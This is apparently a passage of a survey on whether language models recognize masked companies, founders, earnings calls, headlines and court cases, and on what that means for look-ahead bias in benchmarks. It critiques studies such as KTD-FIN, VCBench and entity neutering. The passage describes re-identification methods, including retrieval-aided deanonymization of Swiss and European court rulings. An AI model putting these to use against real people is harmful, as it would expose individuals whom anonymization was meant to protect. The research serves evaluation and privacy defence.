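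Even then, memory would not be the only explanation, because a model with poor numerical reasoning might handle some numbers better than others. The evaluator needs to train and test a statistical model on the perturbed accounts to measure how much useful information the perturbation removed. The evaluator also needs to run the language model on perturbed accounts from after its knowledge cutoff, where it has no memory of the outcomes, to measure how much the new numbers disrupt its reasoning. Only a performance drop larger than both of these effects would be good evidence of recall.

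### Share prices without tickers or dates

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to more recent models, using share prices. It introduces KTD-FIN, a benchmark in which an AI agent trades the 300 stocks of China's CSI300 index. The agent sees only prices, trading volumes and statistics computed from them. The benchmark has four levels of masking, which hide nothing, only the tickers, only the dates, or both.

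When tickers and dates are both hidden, a stock appears under a label such as asset_0042 and a date appears as a day count, but the financial figures do not change. The labels stay the same within a run so that the agent can follow its own trades, but they change between runs. When the agent requests data through software tools, the benchmark converts the request into real tickers and dates, then masks the results before returning them.

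Zhu and colleagues gave ten models exactly what a trading agent would see for 200 combinations of stock and date. Each model had to list five possible tickers and guess the date. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the first ticker listed, at 3.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 also included the right ticker in its list most often, at 10.2%. Zhu and colleagues put the random baselines at 0.3% for the first ticker and 1.4% for the full list, and conclude that the models came within a small margin of them.

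That description is hard to accept as it stands, because the models as a group clearly recognized something. Five random guesses among 300 stocks would succeed 1.7% of the time, or three or four times in 200 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 20 times, and even the weakest model scored 2.8%.

The likely explanation is that the mask leaves one field visible, the stock's board. China's stock exchanges are divided into boards with different limits on daily price moves, and the agent needs to know the board to place valid orders. The models reported the board correctly almost every time, so they could restrict their guesses to stocks on that board.

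This changes the chance rate considerably. On a board with n stocks, five random guesses succeed with probability 5/n. If the sample reflects the size of each board, n/300 of the items come from it, and the board contributes (n/300) × (5/n) = 5/300 to the overall rate. The test covered four boards, which gives

4 × 5/300 = 6.7%

Sampling small boards more heavily would raise the rate further. The ten models averaged 7.0%. For a single guess, the same calculation gives 1.3%, and the models averaged 1.4%. The models therefore did about as well as someone who knew the board and otherwise guessed at random. Even the 10.2% result is not clearly better, because luck would produce a result that high about one time in 25, and ten models took the test. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the mask hides the tickers holds up, although their baseline does not support it.

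The date results are more worrying. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, came within seven trading days of the true date for 16.0% of the items, against a random baseline of 1.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 14.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 10.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 for 1.0%. Guessing habits could explain part of this. The items came from five periods, and a model that always guessed a date inside one of them would beat the baseline without recognizing anything. If each period lasted 43 trading days, like the benchmark's trading windows, always guessing the middle of one would score about 7%. GLM-5.1 scored more than twice that, which suggests that it could sometimes tell roughly when the data was from.

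Zhu and colleagues emphasize that models identified both the ticker and the date at most 1.5% of the time. That figure understates the risk, because a trading agent can profit from knowing the date alone. The CSI300 rose by 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024. An agent that recognized early September and remembered the rally could profit by buying a broad selection of stocks.

### What changed when the tickers disappeared

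Zhu and colleagues also recorded the reasons that Step-3.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, gave for its trades. With tickers visible, it bought the distiller Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" and the chipmaker SMIC partly because it expected the semiconductor industry to recover, although the data contained nothing about either industry. With tickers and dates hidden, the model mentioned only returns, volatility and rankings. With only the dates hidden, it still commented on industries, so the tickers had prompted most of those comments.

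The model's reliance on tickers was even clearer when it received no market data. It made some trades when given a list of real tickers but kept its money in cash when the list contained anonymous labels instead.

Returns changed much less than the explanations did. The table lists median returns over short trading windows, most of them about two months long, during which the agents could use the tools to research stocks.

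| Model | Tickers and dates visible | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | −2.11% | −1.83% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% |

Three of the four models did worse by a point or slightly more when they could not see the tickers and dates. One possible reason is that they could no longer use what they remembered about the stocks, but Claude Opus 4.7 also traded more than three times as much. At the benchmark's trading fees, the extra trades would cost about 0.9 points over 43 trading days, which is most of its decline. Visible tickers therefore influenced what the models wrote and how often they traded, but there is little sign that they helped the models remember anything profitable.

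The benchmark's main results also suggest that any model that recognized stocks despite the masking gained little from it. All ten models traded from January 2024 to April 2026 with tickers and dates hidden, and five beat the index. Zhu and colleagues then subtracted the returns from the market as a whole and from broad styles of investing, such as buying stocks that have recently risen. The remaining return, from picking individual stocks, was slightly positive for Claude Opus 4.7 and negative for the other nine.

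Other trading studies mask their inputs without testing whether a model can still identify the companies. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, a system that uses labels to replace the names and tickers of American companies, and the products and executives in news headlines, but keeps each company's sector. BlindTrade earned 32% in the first seven months of 2025, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 earned 8.5%.

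To check for leaks, Jeon and Lee randomly reassigned the system's predictions among the stocks. The predictions' weak correlation with later returns disappeared, which confirms that they contained some information about individual stocks. The test cannot show whether that information came from analysis or memory, because shuffling would remove the correlation in either case. Jeon and Lee acknowledge that the test does not exclude every kind of leak, and they do not claim that their masking prevents all leaks.

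### Building a mask for founders' careers

A person's career is harder to anonymize than a balance sheet because unusual combinations of jobs and degrees can point to one individual. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they built *VCBench*, a test of whether models can predict which startup founders will succeed. It contains 9,000 profiles of founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. Each profile covers only the founder's life before the company. A founder counts as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or went public at a value above that. By this definition, 810 founders (9%) succeeded.

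Chen and colleagues removed the names of founders and employers, along with locations and dates. They replaced each university's name with its position in an international ranking and each job's dates with a range such as "2–3 years". They merged 314 industry labels into 61, each with at least ten founders, and grouped the values of companies that founders had previously sold. A typical anonymized profile describes a history graduate of the 42nd-ranked university who ran a software company for six to nine years.

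They developed this format by trial and error, asking a model to identify founders after each change and keeping the change only if it made identification harder without removing useful information. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 used web search to identify one founder in under two minutes, largely because a former employer had sold for an exceptional price. They also deleted any founder a model identified at least twice.

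Chen and colleagues ran the final measurement on 300 successful founders, whom they considered the hardest to anonymize. The unmasked profiles in this comparison left out the founder's name but included employers, universities and dates.

| Model | Unmasked profile | Final masked profile |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, without web search | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search | 77.0% | 15.1% |

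The unmasked profiles served as a positive control. Even with employers and dates visible, DeepSeek-R1 could name only about one successful founder in six, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with search could name most of them. In a test without search, the low identification rate on masked profiles therefore reflects both the mask and the model's limited knowledge of founders. A later model with better knowledge could identify more founders from the same profiles.

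Exact university rankings seemed to make founders slightly harder to identify than broad ranking bands did. Gemini identified 12.7% of founders with exact rankings and 15.4% with bands. Its reasoning suggested that it was looking up old degrees in current rankings and reaching the wrong university. This protection is less secure than it looks, because the difference is about eight founders in 300, which could be chance, and a model that used rankings from the right year would not make the mistake.

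Deleting the founders whom models could identify also skews the test toward slightly less famous people. The remaining profiles are harder to identify partly because the most recognizable founders are gone.

### How much recognition could explain

Even a small identification rate for founders could matter, because the models' scores depend on few correct answers. For each model, Chen and colleagues report recall, the share of successful founders whom the model flagged as likely successes, and precision, the share of flagged founders who succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 8.4% and a precision of 37.6%, so it correctly flagged about 68 of the 810 successful founders and wrongly flagged about 113 others.

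If DeepSeek-R1 recognized 1.3% of the successful founders, it recognized 10 or 11 people. In the worst case, it flagged all of them, and only because it recognized them. Recognition would then explain about 15% of its correct flags. Without those founders, it would have about 57 correct flags out of 170, and its precision would fall from 37.6% to about 34%. Random selection would have a precision of 9%, so most of the model's advantage would remain.

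The 1.3% is only about four people in a sample of 300, so the true rate could be as high as 3.4% at 95% confidence. At that rate, recognition could explain about 40% of the correct flags. Without that 40%, precision would be about 26%, still almost three times the rate for random selection.

The same recognition rate matters more for a model that flags fewer people. The next table repeats the worst-case calculation for six models, assuming each recognized 1.3% of the successful founders. Chen and colleagues measured that rate only for DeepSeek-R1, so the other rows are illustrations.

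| Model | Recall | Precision | Largest share of correct flags due to recognition | Precision without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% | 12.6% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 29.1% | 8% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.4% | 37.6% | 15% | 34% |
| o3 | 7.0% | 42.4% | 19% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 53.7% | 30% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0% | 59.1% | 43% | 45% |

Recognition could therefore distort results most for the models with the highest precision. Even a small correction could affect the comparison with human investors. GPT-4o's precision was 3.2 times the rate for random selection, and Chen and colleagues compare this with leading venture capital firms, which choose successful founders at 2.9 times the market rate. In the worst case above, GPT-4o's figure would fall to about 3.0. Chen and colleagues also warn that the multiples may not be comparable, because only 1.9% of founders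 succeed in the real market and investors do not choose from a random list.

A low identification rate is much less reassuring for o3. Chen and colleagues divided the founders into six groups of 1,500 and noticed that some models had unusually high precision in the fourth. They took 300 founders from that group and found that o3 could name 4.3% of them. They conclude that leakage did not cause the high precision, and attribute it to a concentration of founders who had previously sold very valuable companies or taken them public.

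But o3's recall in that group was only 5.9%, or eight correct flags among 135 successful founders. If it could name 4.3% of the successful founders, that would be about six people, enough to account for most of the eight flags. The rate for successful founders was probably higher than 4.3%, because unsuccessful founders make up most of the group and Chen and colleagues' smaller experiments suggest that models identify them about a third as often as successful ones. Recognition could therefore explain all eight correct flags, though it may explain none. Neither the identification test nor the absence of names in the models' written reasoning settles the question.

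Successful founders get more press coverage than unsuccessful ones, so a profile that is familiar to a model is more likely to belong to a successful founder. A model could use that familiarity as a sign of success even if it couldn't produce the founder's name or any facts about the company. This problem mostly doesn't arise with balance sheets.

Scores on the unmasked profiles are consistent with some use of memory. With employers, universities and dates visible, o3's recall rose from 7.0% to 20.6% and its precision from 42.4% to 51.7%. GPT-4o's precision rose from 29.1% to 45.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that memory contributed more to these gains than the extra information did, because the gains were so large. But employers' names are also useful evidence in themselves, since a job at a demanding company may be a sign of a founder's ability.

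Chen and colleagues have published half of the profiles and keep the other half private for scoring. A future model may be trained on the published profiles and their outcomes. It could then recall from the blinded text whether a founder succeeded, without linking the text to a person, and an identification test would not detect this recall.

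## Identification tests on earnings calls and news

In an earnings call, a company's executives discuss the latest quarter with analysts and investors. A transcript contains thousands of words about products, customers and recent events, so it offers many more clues to the company's identity than a balance sheet. Entity neutering is the most thorough attempt to remove those clues, but tests of it have produced conflicting results. After its inventors neutered a large set of news articles, models identified the companies no more often than by chance. When other researchers applied the approach to earnings calls, GPT-4o identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

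### How entity neutering works

Joseph Engelberg, Asaf Manela, William Mullins and Luka Vulicevic proposed entity neutering in 2025. The idea is to keep rewriting a text until a model can no longer tell which company it describes. Wu and colleagues followed their design for earnings calls, in four steps:

1. A language model replaces identifying terms with placeholders.
2. A second model tries to name the company and the date. If it fails at both, the text is finished.
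3. If it succeeds at either, the first model paraphrases the text. It rewrites recognizable phrases and turns "SEC", for example, into "the regulatory body".
4. The second model tries again. If it still succeeds, a new round begins with stricter masking instructions. After three rounds, the evaluator keeps the last version even if the model can still identify it.

Under entity neutering, the model has to replace products, industries, places, slogans and every number as well as names. Replacing only the name would leave identifiable headlines like "Blahblahblah announces release of new iPhone", an example from *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*.

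Engelberg and colleagues anonymized ("neutered") more than 500,000 financial news articles. ChatGPT and other models then did no better than chance at identifying the companies, according to the abstract that Universidad de Chile published for a talk by Mullins. When the company stayed unidentified, the sentiment a model extracted from the neutered article matched that of the original more than 90% of the time, and the two predicted share returns about equally well.

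The 90% agreement suggests that neutering preserved most of the articles' meaning. It is weaker evidence about memory, because a profit warning reads as bad news with or without hindsight. Engelberg and colleagues treat the remaining difference in return predictions as an upper bound on look-ahead bias, although some of that difference may come from useful information that the masking removed.

One weakness of the method is that it stops rewriting a text once the second model fails to recognize it, so a text can pass by chance. Suppose the rewriting removes nothing important, and the second model has a 50% chance of recognizing each new version. Three rounds contain six tests, so the model would recognize only one text in 64 every time. The evaluator would report an identification rate below 2%, yet a different model might still recognize half of the texts. Real tests are not independent,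 and Engelberg and colleagues checked their articles with several models, so this probably does not explain their result. But anyone who uses the method needs a final test with a model that took no part in the rewriting.

The stopping rule is also lenient about dates. Wu and colleagues count a date as identified only if the guess falls within seven days of the call. A text could pass even if the model can place the call in the right quarter, which may be enough for it to recall information about a recession.

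### What GPT-4o recognized in earnings calls

Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the chief executive's opening statement from earnings calls held between January 2006 and September 2023, all before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. They masked the statements using instructions adapted from Engelberg and colleagues, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company, quarter and year.

| Company size | Calls | Company correct | Year correct |
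|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 593 | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| Medium | 586 | 40.8% | 39.9% |
| Small | 466 | 30.9% | 33.3% |

Lucky guessing cannot explain these rates. Companies normally hold four calls a year, so a model that always named the same company could be right for at most about 75 of the 466 calls by small companies, or 16%. GPT-4o also named the right company for at least 85% of the calls by Nvidia, Alphabet, Tesla and Amazon, and for 100% of those by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer.

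The call by the furniture company Ethan Allen shows that identifying details can remain after masking. The masked statement describes a business that makes its own products, sells them wholesale and through a retail division, and has a division for contract work. It operates "design centers", which is what Ethan Allen calls its showrooms. A large order had to be delivered within a set number of days, and production bottlenecks had delayed other shipments. A change in tax law had helped earnings, which suggests the months after the United States cut corporate taxes in December 2017. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. Nobody knows which of these details it used, but few companies would match all of them.

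GPT-4o may also have dated the calls better than its scores suggest. It gave the right quarter and year for only 8% of the large companies' calls. For Meta, it got the year right in 36 of 49 calls but also got the quarter right in only one of those. Guessing the quarter at random would have produced about nine correct answers among the 36.

A score so far below chance suggests that the model and the answer key labeled quarters differently. A call held in January usually covers the fourth quarter of the previous year, so "first quarter" and "fourth quarter" can both describe it. That mismatch would put the year off by one for about a quarter of the calls. GPT-4o's 13 wrong years for Meta fit this closely, as each was off by one year and nearly all were off in the same direction. Apple's fiscal year starts in the autumn, so it reports its first fiscal quarter in January and the two labels agree.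 GPT-4o got both the quarter and the year right for 93% of Apple's calls. If this explanation is correct, the model could place many of the other calls in the right quarter too.

### Why the two tests disagree

The tests differ in the length of the text, the masking procedure and the model asked to identify the company. Wu and colleagues masked the same earnings calls in two ways, which helps to separate the effect of the masking procedure from the other differences. The table compares their results with those of Lopez-Lira and colleagues.

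| Text | Masking | Identifying model | Company named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole call | Entity-recognition software, one pass | GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% |
| Whole call | Entity neutering, up to three rounds | GPT-4o-mini | 9.0% |
| Opening statement, small companies | Language model, one masking prompt | GPT-4o | 30.9% |
| Opening statement, large companies | Language model, one masking prompt | GPT-4o | 65.8% |

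Length alone cannot explain the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' transcripts averaged 9,539 tokens and included more than the chief executive's opening statement, yet GPT-4o-mini named only 9% of the companies after entity neutering. A long text therefore does not necessarily reveal the company, at least to that model.

The repeated checking probably matters more. Lopez-Lira and colleagues list one prompt for masking and one for identification, with no paraphrasing and no second attempt when the mask fails. The Ethan Allen text also suggests that there was no paraphrasing, because it still contains the phrase "With many already initiatives underway", which a paraphrasing model would normally have corrected. They show that a detailed masking instruction is not enough by itself, but they do not test the full procedure that Engelberg and colleagues proposed.

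The two methods that Wu and colleagues compare use different masking models as well as different numbers of rounds, so the drop from 67% to 9% does not measure the effect of the extra rounds alone. The entity-recognition software is a small network that finds names, dates, amounts and similar items but leaves ordinary words such as "phone" or "furniture" in place. It marked 19% of the original text for replacement, whereas placeholders made up 12% of the neutered text. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the amount of text a mask removes is a poor guide to how well it hides the company. Some of the improvement must come from removing better-chosen words, but the comparison does not show how much.

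The 9% identification rate is probably too low for stronger models. GPT-4o-mini is smaller than GPT-4o and likely knows less about individual companies. Wu and colleagues also appear to have measured the final rate with the same identification prompt that decided when to stop rewriting, which favors texts on which that prompt happened to fail. Running GPT-4o, or a current model, on their neutered transcripts would show how much of the gap comes from the procedure and how much from the weaker test.

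The removal of identified articles is another possible explanation for the low identification rate, but it does not seem to be the right one. Engelberg and colleagues left these articles out when they compared sentiment, and doing so before measuring identification would guarantee a low rate. In the abstract, however, the restriction applies only to the sentiment comparison, and the chance-level result covers the neutered articles in general. The removal may have raised or lowered the 90% agreement figure.

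How to interpret a test score depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. In the worst case described earlier, where a model answers every recognized item correctly and guesses the rest, recognizing 9% of the companies would give it a score of about 55% on yes-or-no questions. Recognizing 31% would give it 65%, and recognizing 66% would give it 83%. A score of 60% on earnings calls would therefore be fairly good evidence of analytical skill if the recognition rate were 9%, but very weak evidence if it were 31% or 66%.

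### Single headlines and a month of headlines

Text length matters when the masking stays the same. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 115,000 masked headlines from before its cutoff, one at a time, and divided the companies into ten groups by market value. In the group of smallest companies, GPT-4o named the right company for 0.57% of headlines, compared with 0.20% for a random pick from the group. In the group of largest companies, it was right for 7.53%, compared with 1.41% for a random pick.

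Among the largest companies, always naming the most heavily covered one would have scored almost as well as GPT-4o. That strategy would have scored zero in the other nine groups, where GPT-4o still did about three to five times better than a random pick, so it did recognize some companies. But averaged over the ten groups, it was right only about 2% of the time, so the disagreement with Engelberg and colleagues is small for short news items.

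Lopez-Lira and colleagues then pooled the masked headlines about a company from a single month, using only months with at least ten. The share of the largest companies that GPT-4o named rose to 55.6%, partly because companies with that many headlines are unusually prominent. It is fairer to compare companies of similar size, such as the top group in the single-headline test, with a median value of $174 billion, and the second-highest group in the pooled test, with a median of $191 billion. GPT-4o named 37.8% of the companies in the pooled group, five times the single-headline rate.

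Weak clues add up quickly. If 71 companies are equally likely and each headline fits the true company 1.6 times as well as any of the others, the probability of the true company is only 2.2% after one headline. After ten independent headlines, the combined factor is about 110 and the probability is 61%. An evaluator who tests a mask on single sentences and then gives the model whole documents could therefore miss most of the risk.

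This also suggests that evaluators should test the full input, including everything the model sees across turns or tool calls. An agent that reads thirty masked articles about Company_1 is in the same position as GPT-4o was with the pooled headlines, even if each article passed an identification test on its own.

### Turning headlines into economic logic

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tried a more drastic way of masking headlines about the seven technology companies. GPT-4o first described in general terms how the news in each headline might affect the company, and a smaller model then masked the description. A headline about Amazon launching its Kindle in Mexico became a sentence about extra revenue from new consumers in another location.

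GPT-4o still identified the company from such sentences in 46% of the items about Apple, 28% for Tesla, 22% for Microsoft, 19% for Amazon, 12% for Meta, 3% for Alphabet and less than 1% for Nvidia. Lopez-Lira and colleagues take the higher rates as direct proof that the masking fails.

The Apple figure alone is weak evidence that GPT-4o identified the company from the text, because a model that ignored the text and answered "Apple" 46% of the time would get the same result. But such a model's hit rates for all seven companies could not add up to more than 100%, and GPT-4o's add up to 130%, so it must have used the text to some extent. Its average hit rate of 19% is not far above the 14% expected from guessing blindly among the seven, although it was not told that there were only seven candidates. The mask removed most, but not all, of the identifying information.

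### Recognizing companies after the knowledge cutoff

The earlier figure of 29% for headlines from after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff comes from 133 pooled groups, dated October 2023 to June 2024. GPT-4o named the right company for 38 of them. Each company could supply at most one group a month, so naming the same company every time would have been right for at most nine groups, or 7%.

The measured rate did not fall at the cutoff. For the 21 months just before it, GPT-4o had named 28.0% of the companies. With only 133 later groups, the true rate after the cutoff could be anywhere from about 21% to 37%, so a modest drop could have gone undetected. The economic-logic test shows a similar pattern. After the cutoff, GPT-4o named Tesla for 27% of Tesla's items, almost the same share as before, and did slightly better than before on Microsoft and Amazon.

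GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying companies from single headlines changed little after the cutoff, going from about 2.2% to 1.8% averaged over ten size groups. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the model showed little recall after the cutoff, because its accuracy was close to or below chance in all ten groups. But the chance rate changed much more than the accuracy did. The later sample covered only nine months and included fewer companies, which raised the success rate of a random pick among the largest from 1.41% to 7.14%, while GPT-4o's accuracy for that group only moved from 7.53% to 6.94%. GPT-4o did not know which companies were in the sample, so the smaller pool did not help it, and the comparison with the new chance rate makes its performance look worse than it was.

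In the largest example, from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini named two-thirds of the companies when the masking was simple, even though all of the calls in the identification test came from November 2023 or later, after the model's cutoff. A company's business changes slowly, so a model trained on ten years of Apple news can recognize Apple in news from the following year.

Identification rates therefore reflect both general familiarity with a company and memory of the particular quarter. Evaluators would like to separate the two because only memory of the quarter might reveal what happened next. Running the same identification test on texts from after the cutoff gives a baseline for general familiarity. If the rate before the cutoff is much higher, the model probably remembers specific texts or events. The pooled headlines showed no such excess near the cutoff, so most of the recognition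 there seems to have come from general familiarity.

Items from before the cutoff are still not safe, because a model that recognizes Apple in a text from 2018 can use whatever it remembers about Apple in 2019, however it identified the company. The post-cutoff result does show that a correct name doesn't prove the model knows the outcome.

### Looking for knowledge of later events

Researchers can also test for hindsight without asking the model to name the entity. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, built tests around events that nobody could have predicted from the information supplied. If a model's answers reflect such an event, its training data must have influenced them.

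One test asked a language model to predict the risks companies would face, based on their earnings calls. CXO Advisory's *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Model Training Data* (2024) identifies the model as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. According to Yan and Tang's summary in *DatedGPT*, when the model predicted risks for 2020 from calls held in 2019, 6.8% of its answers contained "COVID-19", a term that did not exist in 2019. The model also mentioned "pandemic" and "supply chain" significantly more often in its predictions for 2020 than for 2019.

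The first result is almost impossible to explain without hindsight, but 6.8% is only a minimum, because hindsight could also produce warnings about travel restrictions or weak demand that don't name the pandemic. The other two terms catch more of these cases but are weaker evidence of hindsight, since a company in 2019 could reasonably have worried about its suppliers. Comparing the two years helps, because such ordinary worries should appear in both.

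Hiding the company's name would do little to prevent this sort of leak, because the pandemic affected nearly every business and the model needs only the year. Replacing "2020" with "next year" would remove the most obvious clue, but GPT-4o dated a third or more of the masked earnings calls to the right year, which suggests that the text often contains others. Evaluators could run the same test on blinded inputs by masking calls from late 2019 and counting how often a model predicts a pandemic. A high count would show that the mask had failed, even if the model could not name any of the companies. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* notes that instructions to ignore later events did not completely remove the bias in Sarkar and Vafa's risk test either.

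Sarkar and Vafa also found look-ahead bias when models predicted election winners from the candidates' biographies. This test needs a stronger assumption, because a biography can contain legitimate evidence about who will win. For example, a candidate who has already won several elections may well be more likely to win the next one. Accuracy above 50% therefore doesn't by itself show that a model used hindsight. That depends on how well an informed reader could have predicted the winners from the biographies at the time.

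Elections are also unusually hard to anonymize, because a politician's career can be as distinctive as a startup founder's. In a two-candidate race, recognizing either candidate is enough to identify the winner if the model can recall that candidate's result. If it recognized each candidate 20% of the time, independently of the other, it would recognize at least one in 36% of races.

A model trained only on text written before an event can still reflect the event's outcome. According to the 2025 conference version of *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, the training data must also be free of survivorship bias, which arises when later events determine which old documents remain available. For example, archives may keep more early articles about politicians who went on to win. A model trained only on pre-election articles from such an archive could favor the eventual winner because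 more of the articles were about that person.

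## Identification tests on court decisions

A published court judgment usually contains the facts of a case and its outcome, so a model trained on the judgment may have memorized who won. Many courts remove people's names before publication, so a model can memorize a judgment without ever having seen those names. In the main identification test on court decisions, models were asked for the names and almost never produced them. For an evaluator who uses court cases as test items, whether the model recognizes the case matters more than whether it can name the people.

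### Swiss rulings and Wikipedia biographies

*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023; published in conference proceedings in 2024) tested language models on 7,673 rulings from 2019 by the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland. Court staff had removed the names with the help of software. The models received up to 10,000 characters of each ruling and had to name the anonymized person. Only the court knew the answers, so a member of the court checked the guesses.

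Two models with 561 million parameters each, both trained on legal text, identified a single person. No other model identified anyone. Most answers were blanks, single letters or words copied from the ruling, such as the names of law firms.

Nobody could tell how many of the rulings were identifiable, so Nyffenegger and colleagues built a second test from 10,000 English Wikipedia biographies. They chose articles of more than 4,000 characters, which favors prominent people, and replaced each person's name with a mask. For most experiments, they also had a model paraphrase the text sentence by sentence. The tested models saw the first 1,000 characters of each text. The masked article on Abraham Lincoln still mentioned the 16th president of the United States and his assassination in 1865.

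An answer counted as a partial match if any of a model's top five guesses shared any part of the true name, so "Max Orwell" would match "George Orwell". A stricter score counted only last names, and the main score combined the two:

score = 0.35 × partial match + 0.65 × last-name match

The table shows some of the best results. The last column is calculated from the other two scores, and the sizes of the two OpenAI models are unofficial.

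| Model | Parameters (billions) | Partial match | Combined score | Last name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,800 | 71% | 0.65 | about 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 | 52% | 0.46 | about 43% |
| mT0 | 13 | 37% | 0.31 | about 28% |
| Flan-T5 | 11 | 37% | 0.30 | about 26% |
| Flan-T5 | 3 | 35% | 0.29 | about 26% |

A partial match can be luck, since guessing a common first name is enough to count. But GPT-4's matches were mostly close to the full name. Its best guess differed from the true name by an average of 17% of the name's length, compared with 42% for mT0.

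### Why the models recognized Lincoln but not a Swiss debtor

Wikipedia prints the name beside the facts, and the models had probably been trained on many of these biographies. Paraphrasing offered little protection. For five of the best open models, the partial-match rate averaged 35% on 1,000 characters of original text and 33% on the same amount of paraphrase. With eight sentences of each, the rate was 33% on the original and 28% on the paraphrase, but the paraphrased sentences were a third shorter. The models had evidently learned facts about the people as well as the wording of the articles. In *Deanonymisation risk*, Evert (2025) calls similar tests on Wikipedia pages about famous actors artificial, and the same objection applies here.

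A Swiss ruling gives a model much less information about who is involved. The published text never contained the name, so the model has to learn it elsewhere, usually from a newspaper, and then connect it to the ruling. Nyffenegger's talk *Anonymität in Gefahr* lists three requirements: the press must have covered the case in enough detail, the ruling must contain distinctive details such as the sentence or a technical term, and the model must be able to link the two. Most rulings probably never reached the press. Nyffenegger and colleagues, for example, print one about a debtor who objected to the seizure of a bank balance.

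The test also gave GPT-4, the strongest model, little chance to succeed. It received only the 50 rulings for which other models had produced the most plausible guesses, and it mostly answered that it did not know, despite an instruction to guess. Nyffenegger and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it not to reveal personal data or speculate. If so, its answers are weak evidence of whether it could identify anyone. The near-zero result on the full set comes mostly from small models that fill in missing words, and on Wikipedia such models did worse than text-generating ones.

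### Supplying the news articles

Nyffenegger and colleagues re-identified seven rulings by hand, matching details such as the file number or the penalty to newspaper reports. When the models had to rely on memory, they named nobody in these rulings either. With only seven cases, the true re-identification rate could still be as high as 35% at 95% confidence.

The researchers then gathered roughly 100 articles about each case and added 1,000 unrelated ones. For each ruling, a retrieval program picked the five passages most similar to a summary of it. With these passages, GPT-3.5 identified four of the seven people and GPT-4 identified five, although each model gave the full name only once. Both models missed the two cases the researchers had found easiest.

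GPT-4 could therefore often link a ruling to a person once it had the relevant articles. The experiment is less informative about how easy those articles are to find, because the researchers had collected them partly by searching for the person's name.

### Model size, input length and instruction tuning

The Wikipedia set was large enough to show that larger models within a family were better at identification, though the gains leveled off at around 3 billion parameters on average. Flan-T5 improved only from 35% to 37% when its size nearly quadrupled. GPT-4 reached 71%, so this was not a general limit, but GPT-4 differed from the open models in more than size.

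Longer inputs improved identification a great deal up to about 2,000 characters and very little after that. As the input grew, a model with only 355 million parameters, tuned to answer questions about a text, came to perform almost as well as the best open models.

Models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, also did much better than untuned versions with the same pretraining data. The untuned versions had presumably stored much the same facts but often did not treat the prompt as a request for a name. Some models scored below a baseline that guessed common names. An evaluator who sees such a result should first check whether the model interpreted the question correctly.

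### What has changed since 2023

No published test appears to measure whether a leading model from 2025 or 2026 can name the people in anonymized court decisions from memory. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cites the Swiss study for the conclusion that the risk is low.

In the closest later test, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had masked names, dates, places and other details. Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, tried to restore each masked item using documents retrieved from a database.

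| Documents in the database | Direct identifiers restored | All masked items restored |
|---|---|---|
| Court summaries, legal reports and synthetic articles | 6.6% | 15.3% |
| The original judgments as well | 81.5% | 57.2% |

These are shares of masked items, so they do not measure how many people the model identified. But they suggest that the main obstacle was missing information, as in the Swiss experiment with news articles. The results of a large model that had memorized the original judgments would be closer to the second row than those of a 4-billion-parameter model with general documents.

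The 2023 failure does not show that current models would fail. Leading models are now instruction-tuned, can read a whole ruling, and have been trained on several more years of news. Models have also identified masked subjects in other fields. Fezzi's four models recognized many of the masked cancer trials, and in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of anonymized interview transcripts without web search. But even a better model cannot recall a name that no available text connects to the case. The identification rate may therefore still be very low for obscure Swiss litigants, but it could be much higher for people in widely reported trials.

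### How legal benchmarks hide the parties

Legal prediction benchmarks usually give a model the facts of a case and ask how the court ruled. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) introduced a dataset of about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Its models learned from cases up to 2013 and predicted whether the court had found a human-rights violation in cases from 2014 to 2018.

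To see whether the models relied on details such as nationality, the researchers also trained and tested them on an anonymized version. Software replaced every name, place or other entity it recognized with a label, so "Kharkiv" became LOCATION. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights both outcomes equally.

| Model | Original text | Anonymized text |
|---|---|---|
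| Word-frequency model | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| BiGRU-Att | 79.5 | 78.9 |
| HAN | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| HIER-BERT | 82.0 | 80.1 |

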